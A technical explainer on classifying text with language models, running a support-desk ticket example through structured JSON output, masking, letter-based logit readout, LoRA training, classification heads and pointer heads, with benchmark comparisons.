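The order of the fields matters because the model can't revise what it has already written. If `team` comes before `reason`, the reason can only justify a label the model has already chosen, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A validator won't detect this, because JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered. The grammar has to fix the order, so a developer should check a few raw answers to confirm that the engine writes the fields in the schema's order.

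The reason field isn't always worth including. In Bartlett's timings, one sentence of explanation doubled the time to write the answer. Reasoning also adds little accuracy on simple labels. A support desk could include the field for `refund_amount`, where the customer may mention several charges, and leave it out of a schema that only routes tickets. For long calculations, a free-text draft is better because the model doesn't have to escape quotation marks and backslashes while it reasons.

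A closed list also needs a way out. Suppose someone writes to the support desk to ask about job openings. The model might give 0.80 to `hr`, 0.10 to `sales`, 0.06 to `account`, 0.03 to `billing` and 0.01 to `technical`. The desk has no `hr` label, so the mask removes it and divides the rest by 0.20, and `sales` rises to 50%. The result looks like any other valid answer, although the model considered every label on the list unlikely. An `unknown` label, explained in the prompt, gives that probability a valid place to go:

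```
"team": {"enum": ["billing", "technical", "account", "sales", "unknown"]}
```

Allowing `null` in `refund_amount` lets the model leave the amount unspecified when a customer asks for "the extra charge" back without naming a figure. If the schema allows only a number, the model has to invent an amount or write 0, which the program would interpret as the customer wanting no refund.

Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Chavan tested an `unknown` label, so this advice rests on the arithmetic of masking. A model may also use the label for tickets it could have sorted, so the desk should track how often `unknown` comes up and have someone read a sample of those tickets.

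A team that runs its own server can also log the feasible mass, which is 0.20 for the job inquiry, and send a ticket to a person when the value is low. Across Reddy and colleagues' drafts, feasible mass had a correlation of 0.71 with correctness, but it is only a rough signal. When they sampled five drafts per problem, taking the majority answer beat picking the draft with the highest feasible mass, by 50.0% to 47.0% for the 3B model and by 39.4% to 35.2% for the 8B model.

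## Getting a label in one step from the model's own output layer

The support desk can take `team` out of the generated JSON. The field has only four possible values, so a program can pick one using the model's next-token scores and write it into the record. This saves the decode steps and avoids two biases that come from treating a label as text.

### Why the wording of a label matters

Without enforcement, a model may add extra text even when asked for a very short answer. In *Koa-decision*, a Salesforce paper on one-step classification, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 30 intents numbered 0 to 29 and asked for only the number. About one reply in six contained something else, such as "3: Apologise".

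A mask would prevent this, but labels also split into different numbers of tokens. To compare labels as text, a program multiplies the probabilities of each label's tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} P(y^j \mid x, y^1, \dots, y^{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y^j$ is the $j$th token of the label. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long labels tend to score lower. The usual correction averages the log probabilities over the label's tokens, but this can favor long labels. Suppose `billing` is one token with probability 0.4, and the desk has renamed `account` to `account_access`, which splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.99 and 0.99. The product is 0.4 for `billing` and 0.098 for `account_access`. The averages correspond to probabilities of 0.40 and 0.46 per token, so `account_access` scores higher because its last two tokens are nearly certain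 given the first.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the other bias. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of saying the same thing compete. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" isn't an option, but it is a likelier string than "whirlpool bath" and takes probability away from it. In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

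The same thing could happen to the double-billing ticket if the prompt doesn't list the labels. Suppose the model gives 0.25 to `payments`, 0.20 to `billing`, 0.15 to `refunds` and 0.24 to `technical`. The first three names mean the same team and total 0.60, but of those three only `billing` is on the desk's list, so the ticket gets labeled `technical`.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability after a short neutral text:

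$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For the ticket, $x_{\text{domain}}$ could be "The right team is:". If `billing` has a probability of 0.05 after that text and `technical` has 0.12, their scores are 4 and 2, so the label is `billing`. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of commonsense questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy science questions, so it isn't a safe default.

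Competition between synonyms doesn't always change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for this. If the gap between the top two labels is larger than the total probability of everything that isn't on the list, the winner would stay the same even if all the outside probability went to the runner-up. The ticket example fails this test, because the gap is only 0.04 and `payments` and `refunds` alone hold 0.40. Listing the labels in the prompt should help, as it does with masking.

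### Comparing letters instead of words

A simpler solution is to give every label a symbol that is a single token and has no synonyms. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and stops exactly where the answer would begin. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, a PayPal study of single-pass classifiers, use a JSON layout from an open project called SemIf. For the ticket it would look roughly like this:

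```
{"evidence": "Your app billed me twice for March. Please send back ...",
 "criterion": "Which team should handle this ticket?",
 "options": [
   {"letter": "A", "description": "billing: charges and refunds"},
   {"letter": "B", "description": "technical: errors and crashes"},
   {"letter": "C", "description": "account: logins and passwords"},
   {"letter": "D", "description": "sales: new plans and upgrades"}]}
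```

An instruction asks for one uppercase letter, and the prompt ends with the marker that opens the model's turn. One forward pass then gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The program keeps the logits of the four letters, ignores the rest, and applies a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_{\ell_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_{\ell_j})}, \qquad z = W h$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes for the last position in the prompt. $W$ is the output layer, a matrix with one row per token, so each logit is the dot product of one row with $h$. There are $K$ options, and $\ell_k$ is the letter of option $k$. We call this method the letter readout.

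The calculation below uses made-up logits for the double-billing ticket. Subtracting 18 from every logit first keeps the numbers small and doesn't change the result.

| Letter | Team | Logit | Exponential of (logit − 18) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | billing | 18.0 | 1.000 | 78.4% |
| B | technical | 16.5 | 0.223 | 17.5% |
| C | account | 15.0 | 0.050 | 3.9% |
| D | sales | 12.0 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

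The exponentials add up to 1.275, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A logit of 19 for `Sure` wouldn't change the result, because the program never reads it. The program then looks up A in its own table and writes `billing` into the record, so it can't produce an invalid label.

The arithmetic is the same as in constrained decoding with a mask that allows four tokens. But the distortion that gave this ticket the label `account` in the earlier example can't occur, because each letter is a complete answer and there are no later tokens for the mask to block.

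The model also has nothing to decode, so the only wait is for it to process the prompt. Weng and colleagues timed single questions on one H100, a data-center GPU, at 20.5 ms for a 2-billion-parameter model and 83.2 ms for a 35-billion-parameter model.

The desk can ask about `urgent` in the same way, with two options. Both questions come after the same ticket text, so the server can process the ticket once and reuse the stored results.

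The letter readout needs no training. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested it in *Releasing the Inner Jev* on unmodified open models, using 2,352 questions about routing, policy rules and similar decisions. Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 out of 100 on a measure that averages accuracy above chance with calibration, the match between stated probability and how often the answer is right. Numbering the options instead gave about the same score, 80.5. But a number needs a forward pass for each digit and another to determine that the number has ended, so they kept the letters.

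The program does need access to the logits. A team running its own server has them, but a hosted model may not return them.

### Symbols with meanings of their own

Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025), in *SALSA*, used the same idea, but their prompt includes the start of the model's answer (an opening tag followed by a placeholder), and the program reads the logits at the placeholder's position. On seven standard test sets, they compared this with letting the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, write its answer freely and then parsing the text. Without any training, the one-step method was more accurate on six, by 0.1 to 4.3 points, and 0.6 points less accurate on the other.

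They also tested which symbols to use. The task, RTE, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its validation set has about 300 examples. The table shows accuracy before and after training on the task.

| Symbol for "follows" / "doesn't follow" | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 90.6% | 95.1% |
| 1 / 0 | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| A / B | 91.3% | 94.5% |
| B / A | 90.2% | 94.2% |
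| Y / N | 85.5% | 95.4% |
| N / Y | 44.7% | 94.0% |

When N stood for "follows", the untrained model did worse than chance even though the prompt stated the mapping clearly, probably because N kept some of its usual meaning of "no". Even the natural mapping, Y for "follows", did worse than plain letters or digits, so symbols that already mean something seem to be a poor choice. Training removed nearly all of these differences.

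The ticket prompt has a milder form of this problem. B stands for `technical` but is the first letter of `billing`, and A stands for `billing` but is the first letter of `account`. Berdichevsky and colleagues didn't test clashes like these. A team that uses an untrained model could check whether they matter by running a few hundred old tickets with the options in a different order.

### Training the model and leaving the output layer alone

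An untrained model knows the teams only from their descriptions in the prompt. If the desk has a lot of sorted tickets, it can train the model on them, and the usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Decision Model Factory* (2026) gives the definition. Training leaves each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, as it is and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, a program can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the trained model runs as fast as the original.

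SALSA's version used rank 8 and trained 103 million parameters, about 0.15% of the model. The loss is cross-entropy over the label tokens, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. Accuracy on RTE's validation set rose from 90.6% to 94.2%. On the official test sets, SALSA beat the three best entries on the public leaderboard in two of seven tasks and tied for first in a third, which Berdichevsky and colleagues count as three wins. They acknowledge that Llama 3.3's original training data may have included some of the test examples. In their comparison on RTE, SALSA also learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the same model with a new classification head.

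Eikos, an open project by Caio Vicentino, combines the letter readout with LoRA and publishes its recipe and a set of about 25,000 training decisions. Its targets are often probabilities instead of single right answers. For a ticket that could reasonably go to two teams, the target might be 0.7 for `billing` and 0.3 for `account`, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

where $y_k$ is the target for option $k$. The model then learns to be unsure about tickets that really are ambiguous. The recipe also shuffles the options for every example, so the model can't learn to favor a position. During training only, the model also learns to write a short rationale for each answer.

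Weng and colleagues applied this recipe to three more models and tested whether also training the output layer would help. The letter readout uses 26 rows of that layer, one per letter. They trained a 1B and a 2B model twice each, once with the letter rows frozen and once with the letter rows trained alongside LoRA, keeping the data, schedule and random seed the same.

| Model | Test | Letter rows trained | Letter rows frozen |
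|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 7,371 mixed items | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| 1B | 7,371 mixed items | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| 2B | 111 hard items | 63.1% | 67.6% |
| 1B | 111 hard items | 48.6% | 54.1% |

Training the rows gained 0.41 points on the large test for both models and lost about five points on the small one, but none of these differences is statistically significant. To measure variation between runs, Weng and colleagues compared the frozen 2B run with an earlier, nearly identical one. The two differed by 1.1 points on the large test, so variation between runs could easily explain a gain of 0.41. With only one seed per version, the comparison could also have missed a benefit of about a point.

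Geuter and colleagues got a similar result with larger models. Their method raised Gemma 4 31B from 79.6 to 89.0 and three other models by 7.8 to 15.7 points. LoRA accounted for most of the gain, and training only the letter rows brought little or nothing. That makes sense because LoRA can change the hidden state to suit the existing letter rows, while training only the rows leaves the hidden state unchanged.

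In normal generation, each position can use only the text before it. Geuter and colleagues also removed this restriction in three of their four models, which is possible only because the models don't generate text. The representation of the ticket's first words can therefore depend on its last ones.

### Labels that change without retraining

Letters can stand for only 26 labels, and two-digit numbers may take two tokens. Koa-decision avoids both problems by adding new tokens to the vocabulary. Dai and colleagues reserve up to 500 of them. Each has its own entry in the model's input and output layers, and none can appear in a customer's message. The prompt pairs each label and its description with one of these tokens, and the program compares their logits as it would for letters.

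Koa-decision shuffles the pairing of labels and tokens for every training example, so `billing` might be token 17 in one example and token 402 in the next. The model can get the answer right only by reading the list in the prompt. If `billing` were always token 1, the model could learn that pairing and ignore the descriptions, and a new team would require new training. Dai and colleagues report that without the shuffling, models memorized the tokens and failed on new pairings.

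They checked this on a task with 30 intents that uses both video and text. In each of ten runs, they drew 30 tokens at random from the pool of 500 and assigned them to the intents. Accuracy averaged 61.6% and ranged from 59.2% to 63.4%, compared with 62.7% for the original pairing. So if the support desk adds a `privacy` team, it only needs to add a line to the prompt.

The most relevant test used 587 requests from a Salesforce chat agent, where each intent triggers an action and the list of intents changes over time. Dai and colleagues sent the requests to every model one at a time through the same interface.

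| Model | Accuracy | Median time relative to Koa-decision |
|---|---|---|
| Koa-decision, based on GPT-OSS-20B | 85.5% | 1× (0.53 s) |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | about 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.7% | about 3× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.1% | about 7.5× |

The gap to Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model, is 13 requests out of 587, which could be chance. The base model also matters, since Koa-decision built on Gemma 4 26B got 81.4%. None of these models trained on the test set, but the test data is private, so nobody outside the company can check how closely it resembles what Koa-decision trained on.

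Koa-decision's P95 time was 0.63 seconds, 0.1 seconds above its median, while for the frontier models the gap was 0.5 to 1.7 seconds. Its median also stayed within 3 ms of the same value on three quite different tasks. These steady times suggest that most of the half second goes to fixed overhead, such as the network and request handling. On Dai and colleagues' own server, a 27B model took about 0.11 seconds to process a batch of two product reviews.

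They also compared Koa-decision with BERT, an older and much smaller model that researchers often use with a classification head. On SST-2, which involves sorting movie-review sentences into positive and negative, BERT scored 70.9% and Koa-decision 95.8%. But BERT had trained on only 32 sentences, 16 per class, out of the 67,300 in the full training set. The SALSA paper lists scores of 94.9% for a larger BERT and 96.4% for RoBERTa, a close relative, after training on the full set. So the comparison is of little use to a desk that has thousands of sorted tickets. It is fair for a desk whose labels change every month, because a fixed head has to be retrained after each change.

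Koa-decision was trained only on English data and does worse in other languages. On a test of intents in six languages, its three versions averaged 68.7% to 73.7%, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o. One of the base models, Mistral-3-24B, scored 78.4% before the training and 68.7% after it. A desk that gets tickets in several languages should train on tickets in all of them.

### More labels than letters

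Weng and colleagues' readout takes up to 26 options per pass, and Geuter and colleagues' version takes 16. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026), another letter readout, accepts at most 26 options and 2,048 tokens of input.

For longer lists, Weng and colleagues run a tournament. The program splits the labels into blocks of up to 26, finds the winner of each block, and then asks the model to choose among the winners. A list of 77 labels takes three passes, which can run at the same time, and a fourth to choose among the winners. The weakness is that two similar labels may land in the same block. If `refund_request` narrowly beats `double_charge` in that block, `double_charge` is eliminated, and the final probabilities don't show that it was close.

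Koa-decision's 500 tokens avoid the tournament, but the prompt still has to describe every label, which takes 7,500 tokens for 500 labels at 15 tokens each. If the list comes before the ticket, the server can store its computation for the list and reuse it for later tickets. The SemIf layout puts the ticket first, which is better when a program asks several questions about the same ticket. For a desk with a long list and one question per ticket, putting the list first is better.

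### Tickets with more than one label

A customer might write that the app crashed during payment and then charged the card twice. That ticket belongs to both `technical` and `billing`, but a softmax makes the options' probabilities sum to 1, so it can give the two labels at best about 0.5 each. It gives the same probabilities when the ticket belongs to only one of the two and the model can't tell which.

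Berdichevsky and colleagues suggest replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a probability by itself:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The program then takes every label above a threshold. The model first has to be trained on examples with several labels, because a sigmoid depends on the absolute size of each logit, while a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Without that training, the ticket's logits of 12 to 18 give all four teams a sigmoid value above 0.9999.

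Dai and colleagues keep the softmax and change the training target, so that the probability is spread over all the labels that apply. The program then selects every label with enough probability. They don't give the exact targets or the selection rule, so other researchers can't reproduce this part. Without any training, a program can prompt the model with a separate yes-or-no question for each team. That takes four short passes for the ticket, and the passes can share the stored results for its text.

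### No room to reason

The model has to reach its answer in the time it takes to read the prompt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Can't Jev Decide?*, tested how this limits it. They wrote logs in which several users join and leave projects, and asked the model which projects one user belongs to at the end. With the letter readout, Qwen3.8-27B was always right when the user had a single entry, and right 77% of the time when the answer depended on two or more entries. When the same model wrote out its reasoning first, it got 96% of the multiple-entry questions right.

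The letter readout had a similar problem with summaries. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary to each log and asked whether it was correct. When the summary left out the latest change, the readout detected the error 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the model with reasoning. A long email thread could cause the same problem if a customer asks for a refund, withdraws the request and then asks again, or if an agent's note at the top is out of date.

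Yang and colleagues found the same limit in all the single-pass classifiers they tested, including Jev, a commercial one, so it isn't specific to letters. Jev's accuracy on the longest histories stayed at 61% when a request to think step by step was added, which isn't surprising, since a model that generates no text can't write out the steps.

Geuter and colleagues added an optional second stage. If the probability of the most likely option is below a set threshold, the original model writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The trained model then reads the question again with the reasoning attached, and the program averages the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities. Because reasoning is slow, the threshold has to be low enough that most tickets skip this stage. The second stage can't correct answers that are confidently wrong, because it only runs when the model is unsure.

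## Training a classification head

The letter readout reuses a few rows of the model's existing output layer. A support desk with thousands of sorted tickets can replace that layer with a much smaller one that has a row for each team. With this classification head, the prompt doesn't need letters or a list of options, because each row stands for one label.

### A layer with one row per label

The network turns a ticket into one internal state for each token. Pooling reduces these states to a single vector $h$, either by averaging them or by taking the state at one chosen position. The head then computes a score for each label and applies a softmax:

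$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z)$$

$W$ has one row of weights for each of the $K$ labels, and $b$ has one constant per label. With 1,024 numbers in $h$ and four teams, $W$ has 4,096 weights and $b$ has 4 constants, so the head has 4,100 parameters. A full output layer for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have 131 million parameters with the same $h$.

The program picks the team with the highest of the four scores. There is no score for `payments`, "Sure!" or a code fence, so the head can't return them. It can still pick the wrong team, and it assigns even a question about job openings to one of the four.

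Training uses the cross-entropy loss again, $L = -\log p_y$ for the correct label $y$. Its derivative with respect to row $k$ of the head is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = (p_k - t_k)\,h$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Suppose every weight starts at zero and the first training ticket is the double-billing one. Each team gets 25%, and the loss is $-\log 0.25 = 1.39$. The training step adds $0.75h$, scaled by a small learning rate, to the `billing` row and subtracts $0.25h$, scaled the same way, from the other three. Tickets with a similar $h$ now score higher for `billing`.

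Most teams also train the network below the head, which is called fine-tuning. The head is then only a tiny share of the parameters being trained. In RoBERTa-large, a common choice, it has 4,100 parameters, compared with 355 million in the network below.

### Encoders, from BERT to UltraBERT

Classification heads usually sit on an encoder, a network in which each token's state can depend on the whole text. Google's BERT made this design popular in 2018. During pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The tokenizer puts a special classification token in front of the text, and the head classifies the text from that token's state. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a pretrained encoder typically needs only a few thousand labeled examples to learn a new task.

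BERT could read only 512 tokens, too few for a long email thread. ModernBERT raised the limit to 8,192 and runs faster, and mmBERT extends the same architecture to more than 1,800 languages (*MoganBert-TR*, 2026). UltraBERT, the newest of these models, reads up to 32,000 tokens (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026). On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, BERT-large scores 85.2, RoBERTa-large 88.9, ModernBERT 90.4 and UltraBERT 91.0. All four have 330 to 400 million parameters.

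Park, Lee and Kang pretrained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, but the fine-tuned scores stopped rising after one to two trillion. Hiding fewer tokens during pretraining did help classification. Their small encoder scored 89.5 on GLUE with 6% of tokens hidden, compared with 87.5 with half hidden.

The models that write text are decoders, in which each token's state depends only on the text up to that point. A head on a decoder therefore reads the last token, the only one whose state can depend on the whole ticket. With four labels and 4,096-wide states, the head has 16,388 parameters. It is easy to build but seems to have no advantage over reading label tokens, which did better than a new head in the SALSA comparison. Encoders also classify better than decoders of equal size. *NeoMME* (2026) cites evidence for this from Ettin, a project that trained matched encoders and decoders on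 the same data.

### How many labeled examples it takes

A small model trained on only a few examples is less accurate than a large model given just a prompt. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that small local classifiers trained on five labeled examples per class were up to 18 points less accurate than a plain request to Jev, the commercial single-pass classifier.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026), an encoder with a new head, trained on 64 examples in total, averaged 87.8% on 11 datasets, and scores on some datasets varied by up to 12 points between runs. Prompt-based fine-tuning, which scores ordinary label words with the encoder's own output layer, reached 91.9%. A likely reason is that a new head starts with no information about the labels, while the output layer already has a row for a word like "positive". With 128 examples, the gap narrowed to about two points.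 All of these runs also used a larger labeled set, usually 1,024 examples, to choose their settings, so they required far more labeled data than the 64 or 128 training examples.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs to clearly beat Jev, which had no labels. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong encoder, and trained Qwen3.5-4B with QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed copy of a model). The Qwen model kept its own output layer, so its results show the value of a larger model, not of a new head.

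| Task | Number of labels | Examples DeBERTa needs | Examples Qwen3.5-4B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Question types | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| Intents (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| Intents (CLINC150) | 150 | more than 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a hair |

The number rises with the number of labels, though the tasks also differ in other ways. A linear head learns each label's weights from scratch, so it can't learn a label that has no training examples. With 100 training examples for CLINC150, 50 of the 150 intents had no example, and DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev. Each intent question offered only a small group of related intents, so the results don't cover choosing among all 150 at once.

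The first rows of the table apply to a desk with four teams. A few hundred to a couple of thousand sorted tickets would probably be enough.

The desk may need to train a classification head even though its label names look obvious. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the models in 24 published papers with Jev and a prompt. Jev did as well or better on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original model had trained on the paper's labels. The most common reason found for Jev's worse results was a labeling convention that the label's name leaves out. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the name literally and used the label 85 times, while the annotators used it 150 times.

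A support desk has similar conventions. If it sends refunds for app-store purchases to `account`, thousands of old tickets will reflect that rule even if nobody wrote it down.

Šuppa and Kopčan then trained on 500 examples in 13 test setups, using several hundred more examples to choose settings. They measured how much of the gap between Jev and the original model each method closed. Fine-tuned encoders closed a median of 59% and took about 0.4 GPU-hours to train. Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97% and took about one GPU-hour. In a third method, which trained no network, a language model rewrote the questions for Jev and a small statistical model combined the answers. This method closed 72% and cost $1.66 per task. The encoders had only light tuning and were unstable on one dataset, so 59% may be a little low.

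Adding training examples improves accuracy less after the first few thousand. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), increasing the training set from 2,000 to 8,000 movie-review sentences raised BERT's accuracy by 2.0 points.

With very large training sets, encoders match or beat prompted models on most standard tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three BERT-family encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on macro-F1, an average that counts rare labels as much as common ones.

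| Task | Labels | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Review sentences (SST-2) | 2 | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 14 | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

A million requests cost $5 to $33 with the encoders, which ran on two CPU cores without a GPU, and $192 to $2,702 with the prompted models. These figures exclude the cost of labeling. The encoders weren't always faster. On the long IMDB reviews, RoBERTa took a median of 622 ms and GPT-4o took 345 ms. Both large models are now well behind the best available, so a 2026 model might narrow the gap on news topics.

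On a small private task, a larger model may not be worth the wait. *Train After You Measure* (2026) compared a fine-tuned 4B model with a small trained baseline, using labels from one person's email. The 4B model scored 3.3 points higher at sorting emails by type but did worse on a set of yes-or-no questions. It took 1,681 ms per question on an older GPU, compared with 0.7 ms for the baseline. But the baseline never predicted the two rarest types, offers and spam. A small head may likewise never predict `sales` if only one ticket in 500 goes to that team.

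### What a fixed list costs

The labels of a linear head are fixed when training ends. If the desk adds a `privacy` team, $W$ needs a fifth row, which adds only 1,025 parameters. But training that row requires privacy tickets, and the old tickets about deleting data are still labeled `account`. Someone has to find and relabel them first, or the head will be trained on contradictory labels.

At 30 seconds per ticket, a person takes more than eight hours to label 1,000 tickets, while an encoder trains in under half an hour. That much labeling is acceptable for a support desk whose teams change once a year.

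### A pointer head

A head doesn't need retraining when the options change if it scores the text of each option instead of storing a row of weights for it. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) does this with a RoBERTa-sized encoder. The encoder came within 4–15% of a LoRA-trained 1B Llama model and needed less than 1% of the training time. Koa-decision's reserved tokens also avoid retraining, without a new head.

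A pointer head works on a larger decoder. The prompt holds the ticket, the question and the options, and the model reads all of it in one forward pass. The head then takes the state $h$ at the decision position, where the answer would start, and a state $o_k$ from the text of each option. Two matrices project them into a shared space, and the score is a scaled dot product:

$$s_k = \frac{(Ah) \cdot (Bo_k)}{c}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(s)$$

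Here $c$ is a constant. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of options. With 2,560-dimensional states and a 256-dimensional shared space, $A$ and $B$ have 1.3 million parameters in total.

### PayPal's judge of coding sessions

Weng and colleagues, who tested the letter readout, also built a pointer head for use inside PayPal. The company collects records of engineers working with AI coding assistants, about 148,000 so far, to train its own coding model. Each record must be classified by whether the session is really coding, whether it concerns PayPal's own systems, and which of eight kinds of work it is.

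A frontier model had been labeling sessions at about $6.30 per 1,000 and 1.77 seconds each, so labeling all of them would cost around $1,000 and take 73 hours. The stored labels were also out of date. Two new frontier-model judges labeled the same 500 sessions and agreed with each other on 376, but their shared label matched the stored one in only 26.9% of those cases.

The replacement is Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and a pointer head, built on an open project called kev. A script first reduces each session to a few lines containing the first 200 characters of the request, counts of turns, tools and errors, the file types touched, and whether tests ran. Training on about 1,800 sessions that a frontier judge had labeled took 42 minutes on one GPU. At $6.30 per 1,000, labels for that many sessions cost around $11, so a large model can remove most of the labeling cost if its answers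 are good enough to copy.

The first test had 200 held-out sessions, and the 4B model agreed with the frontier judge on 85.0%, 91.0% and 68.0% of the three questions. But 56 of those sessions also appeared in the training data or looked identical to a session that did. These are the results on the other 144:

| System | Coding? | PayPal's own systems? | Which of eight kinds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no model | 67.4% | 50.7% | 21.5% |
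| kev's released 4B model, untrained on the task | 68.1% | 76.4% | 47.2% |
| 4B model after training | 81.9% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| 27B model after training | 79.2% | 91.0% | 66.7% |

The test is too small to separate the 4B and 27B models, so the cheaper one is a sensible default.

These are rates of agreement with one judge, which changed 8.5% of its yes-or-no answers when it labeled 177 sessions a second time. Two frontier judges agreed with each other on 94.2% of the answers about PayPal's own systems, so 89–91% is close to the highest score any model could get. The eight-way question has more room for improvement. The 4B model recognized only 2 of 18 sessions that built a new feature, mostly because the summary doesn't show whether an edit adds something new or changes something that exists.

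The trained 4B model takes 176 ms per session, which costs about $0.06 per 1,000 sessions at $1.25 per GPU-hour. That is roughly 1% of the frontier judge's cost, and no session leaves the company. Weng and colleagues didn't try a small encoder with a linear head on the same summaries. Because the summaries are short and consist mostly of counts, an encoder might perform as well at an even lower cost.

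A pointer head accepts any options, but it may do poorly on a new kind of question. Before the final training, Weng and colleagues tested earlier versions on 100 eight-way questions. kev's released 4B model scored 59%, and a version trained further on the two yes-or-no questions scored 52%. The 27B model, whose head was trained from scratch on only those two questions, scored 14%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The underlying model was capable, but its head had never been trained to choose among eight descriptions. The letter readout may avoid this problem because its output layer is already trained, but nobody has run that comparison on PayPal's questions.

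The list of eight kinds of work also had no "other" option, so the head had to assign one of the eight even to sessions that fit none of them. In an earlier sample, between 28% and 36% of sessions belonged to categories outside the eight.

### Jeva: reading the ticket and the options separately

A pointer head puts the options in the same prompt as the ticket, so the model has to process all of them again for every ticket. Each option's state can also depend on the options before it. kev has a mask that hides the options from one another, but this mask doesn't work with the type of network PayPal used.

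Li and Wang (2026), in *Jeva*, encode every piece separately. For a choice among the four teams, their model goes through these steps:

1. It reads the question and the ticket together, takes the state of the last token and projects it to a vector $z$ of 768 numbers.
2. It reads each option by itself, as in "Option for choice: billing", and projects it to a vector $u_i$ of length 1. This text includes no ticket, no position and no other option.
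3. It compares $z$ with every option, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of the options' information to $z$. A small network then updates $z$ once more. The option vectors stay the same.
4. It scores each option as $s_i = z \cdot u_i$, using the updated $z$, and a softmax over the scores gives shares $q_i$.

Step 3 lets each option's score depend on the other options in the list. Without it, each score would depend only on the ticket and that one option, so adding a fifth team could never change whether `billing` beats `account`. Li and Wang prove that with this step, replacing one option in a list can reverse the order of two others. Such a change can be right. For example, "account" is a reasonable place for a refund request until the list also has a team for payments.

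The order of the options doesn't matter in principle, because step 3 adds them up. Rounding or an exact tie could still make it matter in practice, but Li and Wang found no case in their tests where reordering changed an answer.

The option vectors don't depend on the ticket, so the server can store them. If one request offers billing, technical and delivery, and the next offers delivery, technical and account security, the model has to process only "account security" and the new ticket. This saves little computation when the options are labels of one or two words, but most of it when they are long descriptions or whole documents. The server has to recompute the stored vectors after any retraining.

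Jeva also estimates the probability that any option fits, from the highest score alone:

$$\rho = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\max_i s_i - b}{\tau}\right), \qquad p_{\text{none}} = 1 - \rho, \qquad p_i = \rho\, q_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $b$ and $\tau$ are learned constants. In this example, $b = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.15$, and the softmax divides the scores by 0.2. The double-billing ticket scores 0.9 for `billing`, 0.6 for `account`, 0.5 for `technical` and 0.2 for `sales`. The question about job openings scores highest for `sales`. From highest to lowest, its scores are 0.05, −0.25, −0.35 and −0.65, each 0.85 lower than the ticket's, so the gaps between them are the same.

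| Message | Top score | Top team's share $q$ | Chance that any team fits | Top team's probability | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double billing | 0.90 | 72% | 93.5% | 67.3% | 6.5% |
| Job openings | 0.05 | 72% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 95.3% |

An ordinary softmax sees only the gaps, so it would be equally confident about both messages.

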